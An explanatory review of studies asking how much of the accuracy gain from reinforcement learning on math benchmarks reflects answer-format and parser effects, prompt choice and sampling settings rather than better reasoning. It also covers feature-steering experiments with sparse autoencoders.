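On MATH-500, reinforcement learning still raised accuracy by 12 to 15 points, close to the adjusted ground-truth gain of 13.9. Fair testing of the base model therefore cuts the gain Shao and colleagues reported for ground-truth training by about half. On AIME 2025, the gains were at most 2 points, less than the variation between random seeds.

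Xin and colleagues ran the closest test of the format-only gain when they used random sampling, which raised the untrained model's score and cut the gain from 21.8 points to 8.4. They tested both models with the same settings each time, so this comparison avoids the problem with the recalculated table. It suggests that a low base score accounts for much of the format-only gain on this model, but not all of it.

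The same adjustment has a smaller effect on Wang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They reported a base score of 36.0%, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7%. With the higher base score, the format-only gain from about 1,200 training problems falls from 29.0 points to 13.3, and the format-only fraction falls from 77% to 61%. The correction is uncertain because the 51.7% score is an average over three seeds with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

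### The response from the Spurious Rewards team

The team came closest to replying in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. There, the team acknowledges that papers report different base scores partly because they use different prompts, which makes their absolute numbers hard to compare. It also reports that its main results hold with several prompts. If so, a poor choice of prompt cannot be the only reason for the gains, although this doesn't show how large they would be in the best available set-up.

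The post also includes evidence for the other side. The prompt that raised an untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points was meaningless placeholder text, yet it worked better than Qwen's default prompt, the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt and the one used by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Chen and colleagues, who studied random rewards, likewise warn that this model's base score depends heavily on how the prompt is formatted.

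Shao and colleagues' summary for their 2026 conference presentation still reports large improvements from random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math models. They too attribute these gains to habits the models already had, so the disagreement is mainly about how much of the models' existing ability a fair test would have shown before training.

### Prompts as a cheap alternative to training

Chandak and colleagues argue that training should at least outperform putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which takes almost no resources. Wang and colleagues' results show that this standard can be hard to meet. With one solved problem in the prompt, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B came within 3 points of the MATH-500 score that Shao and colleagues reached with ground-truth training, and beat their final format-only score by 12 points.

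But the baseline depends on which worked examples are used, and four standard examples helped this model much less. A researcher who tries many prompts and keeps the one with the best test score will also overestimate how well it works. It would be fairer to choose the prompt on separate problems, and to choose the trained model's prompt the same way.

If a prompt raises the score as much as format-only training does, the model did not need that training to reach the score. But a prompt can also change how the model solves problems, so the prompt and the training may have changed different things.

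### Other settings that change the score

A second parser can correct scoring errors, but it cannot repair responses damaged by the settings used to generate them. Hochlehnert and colleagues changed these settings one at a time, using nine models that had already learned to reason at length.

Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Changing the cut-off that excludes unlikely tokens moved it by up to 8. The same model's score on AIME 2024 could differ by up to 8 points between computer clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. Low token limits reduced accuracy because they stopped models before they finished answering.

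Instruction-tuned models did worse without their chat template, the standard layout that marks the user's message and the model's turn, but base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without one. Using the same prompt for both can therefore favour one of them. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the best sampling settings for each model separately and using a parser that can recognise equivalent answers.

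Their standardised results also show that gains depended on the starting model. Training from Qwen base models produced clear gains on several tests, but most training from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a model already fine-tuned on long worked solutions, did not. That model started at 84.9% on MATH-500, and three versions trained by one project scored between 84.1% and 85.1%. We would expect this if many gains come from learning to write complete, readable solutions, but a model that starts at 85% also has less room to improve on this test. Another version, DeepScaleR, did improve reliably, reaching 87.8% on MATH-500 and gaining 8 points on AIME 2025.

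### Equalising the models before the test

Another approach is to give both models the same chance to learn the test format before comparing them. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) first trained each model with GRPO on a single problem with a known answer. They then trained it on the test questions without their answers, rewarding each rollout that matched the most common answer in its group.

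The published scores of several fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were on average 27 points higher than the base model's, but the gap nearly vanished after the extra training. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the gap on MATH-500 shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. The base version rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while the version already trained with reinforcement learning fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill models kept an advantage, which Wang and Heckel attribute to what those models had learned from a stronger model.

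Memorising the test questions does not seem to explain the improvement. When Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH-500 and tested on the other half, the scores on the two halves were almost the same.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many published gains reflect familiarity with the task instead of better reasoning. However, their method controls for much more than format. Rewarding the most common answer can teach a model to give its best answer more consistently, and on MATH-500 this stage alone helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B more than the single-problem stage alone. The extra training also resembles the training under study, so it helps the base model more than models that have already had it. The original scores came from other papers with their own test settings, which may explain part of the 27-point gap. The result is good evidence that a base model can catch up with little extra training,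 but it does not measure how much of the gap was due to format.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, gave both models the same prompt format without changing their weights. They selected questions that the base model failed in the ordinary test but answered correctly at least once in many attempts. They then counted how many of these the trained model answered correctly, first with its own prompt format and then with the base model's.

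| Test | Questions | Trained model's own prompt | Base model's prompt | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 125 | 46.4% | 19.2% | 41% |
| DART-Math | 85 | 28.2% | 14.1% | 50% |

Half or more of the improvement on these questions disappeared with the shared prompt, but a substantial part remained. The numbers are small, since 14.1% of 85 questions is only 12. The comparison may also be unfair to the trained model, because it had not been trained on the shared prompt's format, and that mismatch could account for some of the lost improvement.

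The part that remained may not be new ability either. In four comparisons of base and trained models, Li and colleagues gave the base model 200 attempts at each question, and it found the right answer to every question that the trained model newly answered. After DAPO training, Qwen2.5-32B's ordinary score on DART-Math rose from 55.0% to 69.7%, while the share of questions it could answer at least once in 200 attempts fell from 96.0% to 82.7%. Training had made right answers more frequent on some questions and eliminated them on others, but scoring one response per question with a parser would have shown only the gain.

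## Changing the answer marker or the model's formatting features directly

Re-scoring can show how much of a gain depends on the parser, but not what led the model to change its format. In September 2026, two teams looked for the cause by intervening on format. Chang and colleagues changed which answer marker the reward required, then asked the trained models for a different one. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal features that reinforcement learning strengthens, then amplified them in the base model without training it. Both teams' main experiments used base models that were already instruction-tuned.

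### Rewarding the answer but not the marker

Chang and colleagues tested the reverse of a format-only control on GSM8K. Solutions in this dataset end with `####` and the final number, and code such as NVIDIA's *bridge.data.hf_processors.gsm8k* uses this marker to find the answer. The standard reward in the study was 1 only if the right number followed `####`, while the experimental reward required the right answer but not the marker. The table shows the average gain when a strict parser that reads only the number after `####` scores the answers.

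| Model | Gain with marker required | Gain without marker required | Gain attenuation | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.68 points | 7.33 points | 88.3% | 3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 31.15 points | −0.78 points | 102.5% | 2 |

The three Qwen runs without the marker requirement ranged from a loss of 10.41 points to a gain of 21.93. The untrained model scored only about 11% with the strict parser, so in the worst run the model must have almost stopped putting correct answers after `####`. In the best run it probably used the marker more often without being rewarded for it, much as Python use increased under the format-only reward.

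The experiment shows that most of the strict gain depended on rewarding the marker. The small gains don't mean that rewarding correct answers taught the models almost nothing, because a model that solved every problem but boxed its answers would score 0 with this parser.

### Swapping the marker

Chang and colleagues next trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with `####` in both the prompt and the reward, and compared it with a run that used a box in both. The first run gained about 69 points and the second about 7, a reduction of 90%. Two more pairs of runs gave almost the same reduction. The scores during a longer pair of runs show why:

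| Marker | Before training | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `####` | 7.1% | 76.1% | 75.8% | 78.4% |
| Box | 68.8% | 75.8% | 78.0% | 77.1% |

Both runs finish at about the same accuracy, so nearly all the difference in gain comes from the starting score. Qwen2.5-1.5B already used boxes reliably but rarely gave a readable answer after `####`. A format-only reward would therefore probably appear to help this model much more with `####` than with boxes.

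With SmolLM2, the swap made almost no difference to the gain, which was 29.64 points with `####` and 30.60 with a box. Neither marker was familiar to the model. In a related test, when asked to use them, it supplied `####` in only 29% of responses and a box in 17%. Chang and colleagues conclude that the size of a strict gain depends on how familiar the marker is, not on any advantage of one marker over another.

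Familiarity also depends on the prompt's wording. Rephrasing the prompt raised the untrained Qwen model's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%, while its lenient score stayed at 70.7%. Changing a sentence in the prompt therefore produced two-thirds of the strict-score gain that training did.

Sang, Xu and colleagues, in *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, found a similar tendency in newer models. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B scored 81.0% when asked to box its answer, 78.9% with no format instruction, and 39.1% when asked to end with a line beginning "Answer:". Across three tests, 18.1% of its responses to the "Answer:" request had the right answer in a box, so the parser didn't extract it. The figure was 2.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

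Counting those boxed answers would raise Qwen3-4B's combined score from 35.6% to 53.7%, compared with about 75% when the prompt asked for boxes. Sang and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to worse reasoning under an unfamiliar instruction. But their parser for "Answer:" lines required an exact text match, while the one for boxes accepted equivalent expressions. Some of the remaining gap could therefore come from correct answers that the "Answer:" parser rejected.

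### Can a model learn a marker preference by itself?

To change only the marker, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on worked solutions instead of using rewards. They made two copies of 7,377 solutions, identical except for the marker before the final answer. The training prompts contained just the questions, with no format instructions.

| Marker in the training solutions | Strict score when asked for `####` | Strict score when asked for a box |
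|---|---|---|
| `####` | 53.8% | 0% |
| Box | 0.1% | 55.6% |

After training on `####`, the model never boxed its answer when asked to, although the lenient parser found the right answer in 56.2% of those responses. Two other random seeds gave almost the same results.

Both versions were also worse at mathematics than the original model, with lenient accuracy falling from about 70% to about 55%. A model can therefore learn a strong marker preference while its answers get worse. The experiment shows that a marker alone can produce the preference, but it does not show how strongly reinforcement learning would produce it, because fine-tuning copies a fixed text.

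### Asking for a marker that the training did not reward

Lyu found that released models used boxes more often after reinforcement learning. That could be harmless if the models still used a different format on request. To test whether they did, Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each marker and asked every trained model for both markers. They used five random seeds and compared each result with the same untrained model, which used `####` in 95.45% of responses when asked.

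The table shows how often the model, after training on boxed answers, wrote a number after `####` when asked to use that marker. The number did not have to be correct to count.

| Run | Responses with `####` | Change from untrained model | Responses with a box but no `####` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | −35.33 points | 523 of the 526 without `####` |
| 2 | 25.6% | −69.83 points | 980 of 981 |
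| 3 | 98.0% | +2.50 points | 26 of 27 |
| 4 | 59.5% | −35.94 points | 530 of 534 |
| 5 | 21.1% | −74.37 points | 1,038 of 1,041 |

In four runs, the model became much worse at following a request to use `####`, which it had nearly always followed before. When it left out `####`, it almost always used the box that training had rewarded. The same four runs also got worse with two other wordings of the request, tested on 300 questions, while the third run improved with every wording. The problem therefore occurs across different wordings, but the training recipe does not always produce it.

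The interference went in only one direction. Models trained on `####` still boxed their answers at least 99.5% of the time when asked to. This model was more familiar with boxes, so training on them may have strengthened an existing default, while training on `####` may have added a second option.

Chang and colleagues summarise each pair of runs with one number, which they call an interaction:

`interaction = (#### model − box model, when asked for ####) − (#### model − box model, when asked for a box)`

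If both models followed every request equally well, the interaction would be zero. In run 5, the interaction for supplying the requested marker was (99.9 − 21.1) − (99.9 − 99.8), or about 79 points. Across the five runs, the average interaction was 47 points for supplying the marker and 43 points for strict accuracy. It was −0.2 points when Math-Verify read the whole response, so on GSM8K the models had mostly learned to put the answer in a different place.

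A single pair of SmolLM2 runs supports the idea that the reward causes the interference. The interaction for supplying the requested marker was 64 points when the reward required a marker and −6.5 points when it checked only the answer. But the untrained SmolLM2 seldom followed either request, so these runs are not evidence that rewarding answers alone would preserve good request-following.

### The right marker with the wrong answer

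A model can also write the requested marker but put the wrong answer after it. Chang and colleagues took the Qwen2.5-7B model trained on GSM8K with `####` and tested it on MATH-500. In 67 of 500 responses, the model boxed the right answer and then wrote a wrong one after `####`. In one case it correctly found −50 and then wrote "#### 50". In another, 6 + 9i became "#### 69".

GSM8K answers are whole numbers, so the model seems to have learned to put plain digits after this marker. In MATH-500, 320 answers are non-negative whole numbers, and the other 180 are negative numbers, fractions, expressions or other forms.

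| Type of answer | Digits only after `####`, before → after | Right answer after `####`, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number (320 problems) | 191 → 314 | 178 → 246 |
| Other (180 problems) | 3 → 159 | 87 → 13 |

The total fell only from 265 right answers to 259 because a large improvement on one type of problem almost offset a sharp drop on the other. Training changed which answers the model reported as well as where it reported them. A format reward whose check accepts only numbers could teach the same mistake.

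These responses are also hard for a lenient parser. Math-Verify may accept the correct boxed answer and ignore the wrong one after the requested marker. Whether the response deserves credit depends on which answer a person would take as final.

### A human check of the final answers

Chang and colleagues therefore asked people to read 625 responses. Two annotators who had not worked on the models first saw only the question and the response, and recorded the response's final answer, if it had one. They then saw the reference answer and judged whether the recorded answer was right. A third person reviewed their disagreements without knowing which model had produced each response.

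The table compares the gains in points. The lenient parser for MATH-500 is Math-Verify, and that row averages three training runs.

| Model and test | Strict gain | Lenient gain | Human estimate | 95% interval for the human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 64.29 | 4.62 | 2.13 to 4.84 | −27.22 to 30.40 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, GSM8K | 31.31 | 5.16 | 2.42 to 9.80 | −20.05 to 24.26 |
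| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 8.53 | −8.67 | −9.74 to −6.58 | −33.41 to 6.27 |

Each human estimate is a range because the annotators could not settle on one final answer for some responses. The intervals are much wider than these ranges because the samples were small. The Qwen2.5-1.5B comparison, for example, used 166 of 2,638 responses. All three intervals include zero, so the human check alone does not establish that training improved or damaged the final answers.

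The strict gains were too large. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the strict gain exceeds the human estimate by 33.89 to 91.51 points (95% interval). Even the lower end is more than half of the strict gain. This conclusion covers only the saved responses of one trained model.

The lenient parser scored every response, so it can detect smaller changes. The gains it measured, 4.62 and 5.16 points, have intervals of about 2 to 8 points, which exclude zero. The format share, calculated from the gain identity, is about 93% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 84% for SmolLM2. OLMo-2-7B also kept a gain of 3.5 to 4.4 points under Math-Verify in all three runs. Qwen2.5-7B gained 14 points under the strict parser but none under the lenient one.

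A test on 500 newly written arithmetic problems gave the most extreme result. Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict score rose from 11.4% to 98.4%, but its Math-Verify score rose only from 98.0% to 98.4% because the model could already do almost all the arithmetic. SmolLM2 had more room to improve, and its Math-Verify score rose from 75.2% to 81.1%.

### When the formats do not interfere

Some format changes caused little trouble. Chang and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B to answer in JSON or XML. Before this training, the model followed requests for either format at least 97% of the time. After training on one format, it followed requests for the other at least as well as before, and the interaction averaged only 0.45 points across three seeds.

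Gains in the strict score were also small when the model already used the training format. Qwen2.5-1.5B boxed 89% of its MATH-500 answers before training, and the strict and lenient parsers gave nearly the same starting score. Across three training runs on mathematics problems with boxed answers, the strict score rose by 2.2, 1.4 and 0 points, and the lenient score by 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4.

Familiarity does not fully predict interference, though. Qwen2.5-7B also followed 95% of requests for `####` before training, and four of its five runs still got much worse. The JSON and XML experiment used a different model as well as different formats, so we can't tell whether the model or the formats prevented the problem.

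### Finding formatting features inside a model

The experiments so far changed the training or the prompt. Du and colleagues instead changed the numbers that a model computes while it writes. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rewrite this list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

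`activations ≈ constant + strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + …`

Each direction is a feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes training the autoencoder to reproduce the activations accurately while using few features at a time. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

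Steering adds a chosen feature to the activations while the model runs. In Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* demonstration, turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature led the model to suggest spending $10 on the toll to drive across the bridge. Steering involves no training, so researchers can use it to test whether a feature affects what the model writes.

Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 600 steps, rewarding correct answers that appeared inside a box or an answer tag. They saved 13 versions of the model, including the untrained one. They trained a single autoencoder with 12,288 features on activations from near the last layer of all 13 versions, so a given feature is the same direction in each.

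With separate dictionaries for different training steps, it would be hard to tell whether the model or the dictionary had changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two large dictionaries trained with different random seeds shared only 30% of their features. A shared dictionary avoids this problem when comparing training steps, but training it with a new seed could still produce a different list of features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features which vary between seeds respond mostly to rare surface details of the text and have little effect individually. The exact formatting features that Du and colleagues list may therefore matter less than the effect of adding them together.

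Only about ten features changed substantially during training. Those that strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of typeset mathematics, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Those that weakened responded to connecting words and to the people, objects and units in a problem. About 86% of the total strengthening occurred in the first 50 training steps, which fits with format-only runs levelling off early.

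*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) also supports the idea that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts existing features. It compares a base model with two trained versions, using one dictionary of features for all three. Fine-tuning on worked examples produced many features specific to the fine-tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced far fewer.

### Turning up the features without training

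Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the untrained model with this formula, where α sets the strength:

`steered activations = activations + α × (sum of the chosen directions)`

They scored each response with a strict parser, which required a box or answer tag, and a lenient one.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Format compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
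| Steered, α = 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steered, α = 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered, α = 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Steered, α = 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

At α = 10, steering matched reinforcement learning on all three measures without changing any weights. Adding random directions did not produce the same peak. At α = 20, the model stopped producing useful answers. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a similar pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, where moderate steering left general ability mostly intact and stronger steering damaged it.

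Du and colleagues state in their abstract that steering recovers "around 80%" of the gain from training, but the figure from their table is about 113%, since strict accuracy rose by 14.2 points with steering and 12.5 with training. They also picked the best of four steering strengths using the same problems they used to measure accuracy, which makes steering look slightly better than it would on new problems.

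Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/120, so the test probably had 120 problems. If so, steering gave 17 more right answers under the strict parser and 7 more under the lenient one. The lenient scores have wide, overlapping intervals (20% to 36% before steering and 26% to 42% after), so there is no clear evidence that steering helped the model solve more problems. But the test is too small to rule out a real improvement, and a gain of 7 answers would equal about 40% of the strict gain.

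"Formatting" is also too simple a label for these features, because steering may change how the model works through a problem as well as how it presents the answer. The most strengthened feature responds to arithmetic operators, and steering made the model write more operators and fewer content words. Anthropic likewise found in its steering experiments that the text that activates a feature does not always predict the effect of turning it up.

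Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) show in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* that a small change in wording can affect the whole solution. They left the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B unchanged and used reinforcement learning to find one direction to add at its last layer. This closed more than half the gap between the untrained and fully trained models on six mathematics tests. The direction mainly made the model more likely to begin its response with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt instead raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the learned direction's gain.

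An opening word probably leads the model into a kind of solution that it finishes or gets right more often, since the word does not move the final answer to where a parser can find it. The effect was weaker in a Llama model, whose favoured opening was "Step".

### Arithmetic features and longer training

Steering worked much less well for features tied to arithmetic. Du and colleagues identified a set of these features that were active in correct solutions to hard problems. Adding them to the untrained model recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain. The trained model depended on them, since removing them lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%. Removing a set of formatting features changed that accuracy by less than 1 point.

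These features stayed active during a response in the trained model but faded in the untrained one. Du and colleagues suggest that arithmetic depends on a process the model has to sustain, not on a fixed direction that researchers can add. If so, steering tests reproduce format changes better than reasoning changes, and the success of the formatting features does not show that the model learned only format.

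Results from longer training suggest that the model learned more. The first run seemed to level off only because its schedule kept shrinking the updates. After 2,000 more steps with updates of constant size, lenient accuracy reached 0.408, up from 0.300. Strict accuracy also reached 0.408, up from 0.050, because 98% of responses now used the required format. The starting figures appear to be from the untrained model, so the increases cover all of the training.

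The format share of this longer run is about 70% by the gain identity. If the test again had 120 problems, the lenient gain is 13 problems, or slightly less than two standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent.

Worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained model from 39.6% to 74.8% on GSM8K, close to the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500 they raised it from 36.0% to only 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after reinforcement learning. The examples matched nearly all of the gain from training on the easier test but about a third of it on the harder one.

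The untrained model could already produce the new right answers, as in the comparisons by Li and colleagues. Du and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 64 attempts at each of 29 GSM8K problems that it answered correctly only after training, and it solved all 29 at least once. The parser can also affect whether training appears to make new problems solvable. Chang and colleagues compared 256 attempts per problem before and after training. They counted 49 newly solved problems and 5 lost ones with the strict parser, but 3 newly solved and 10 lost with Math-Verify.

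Both teams worked with models of at most 7 billion parameters. The strengthened features looked similar in models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the causal test, removing features, gave clear results only in the smallest. The autoencoder also failed to reproduce about half of the variation in that model's activations, so the analysis could have missed other changes.
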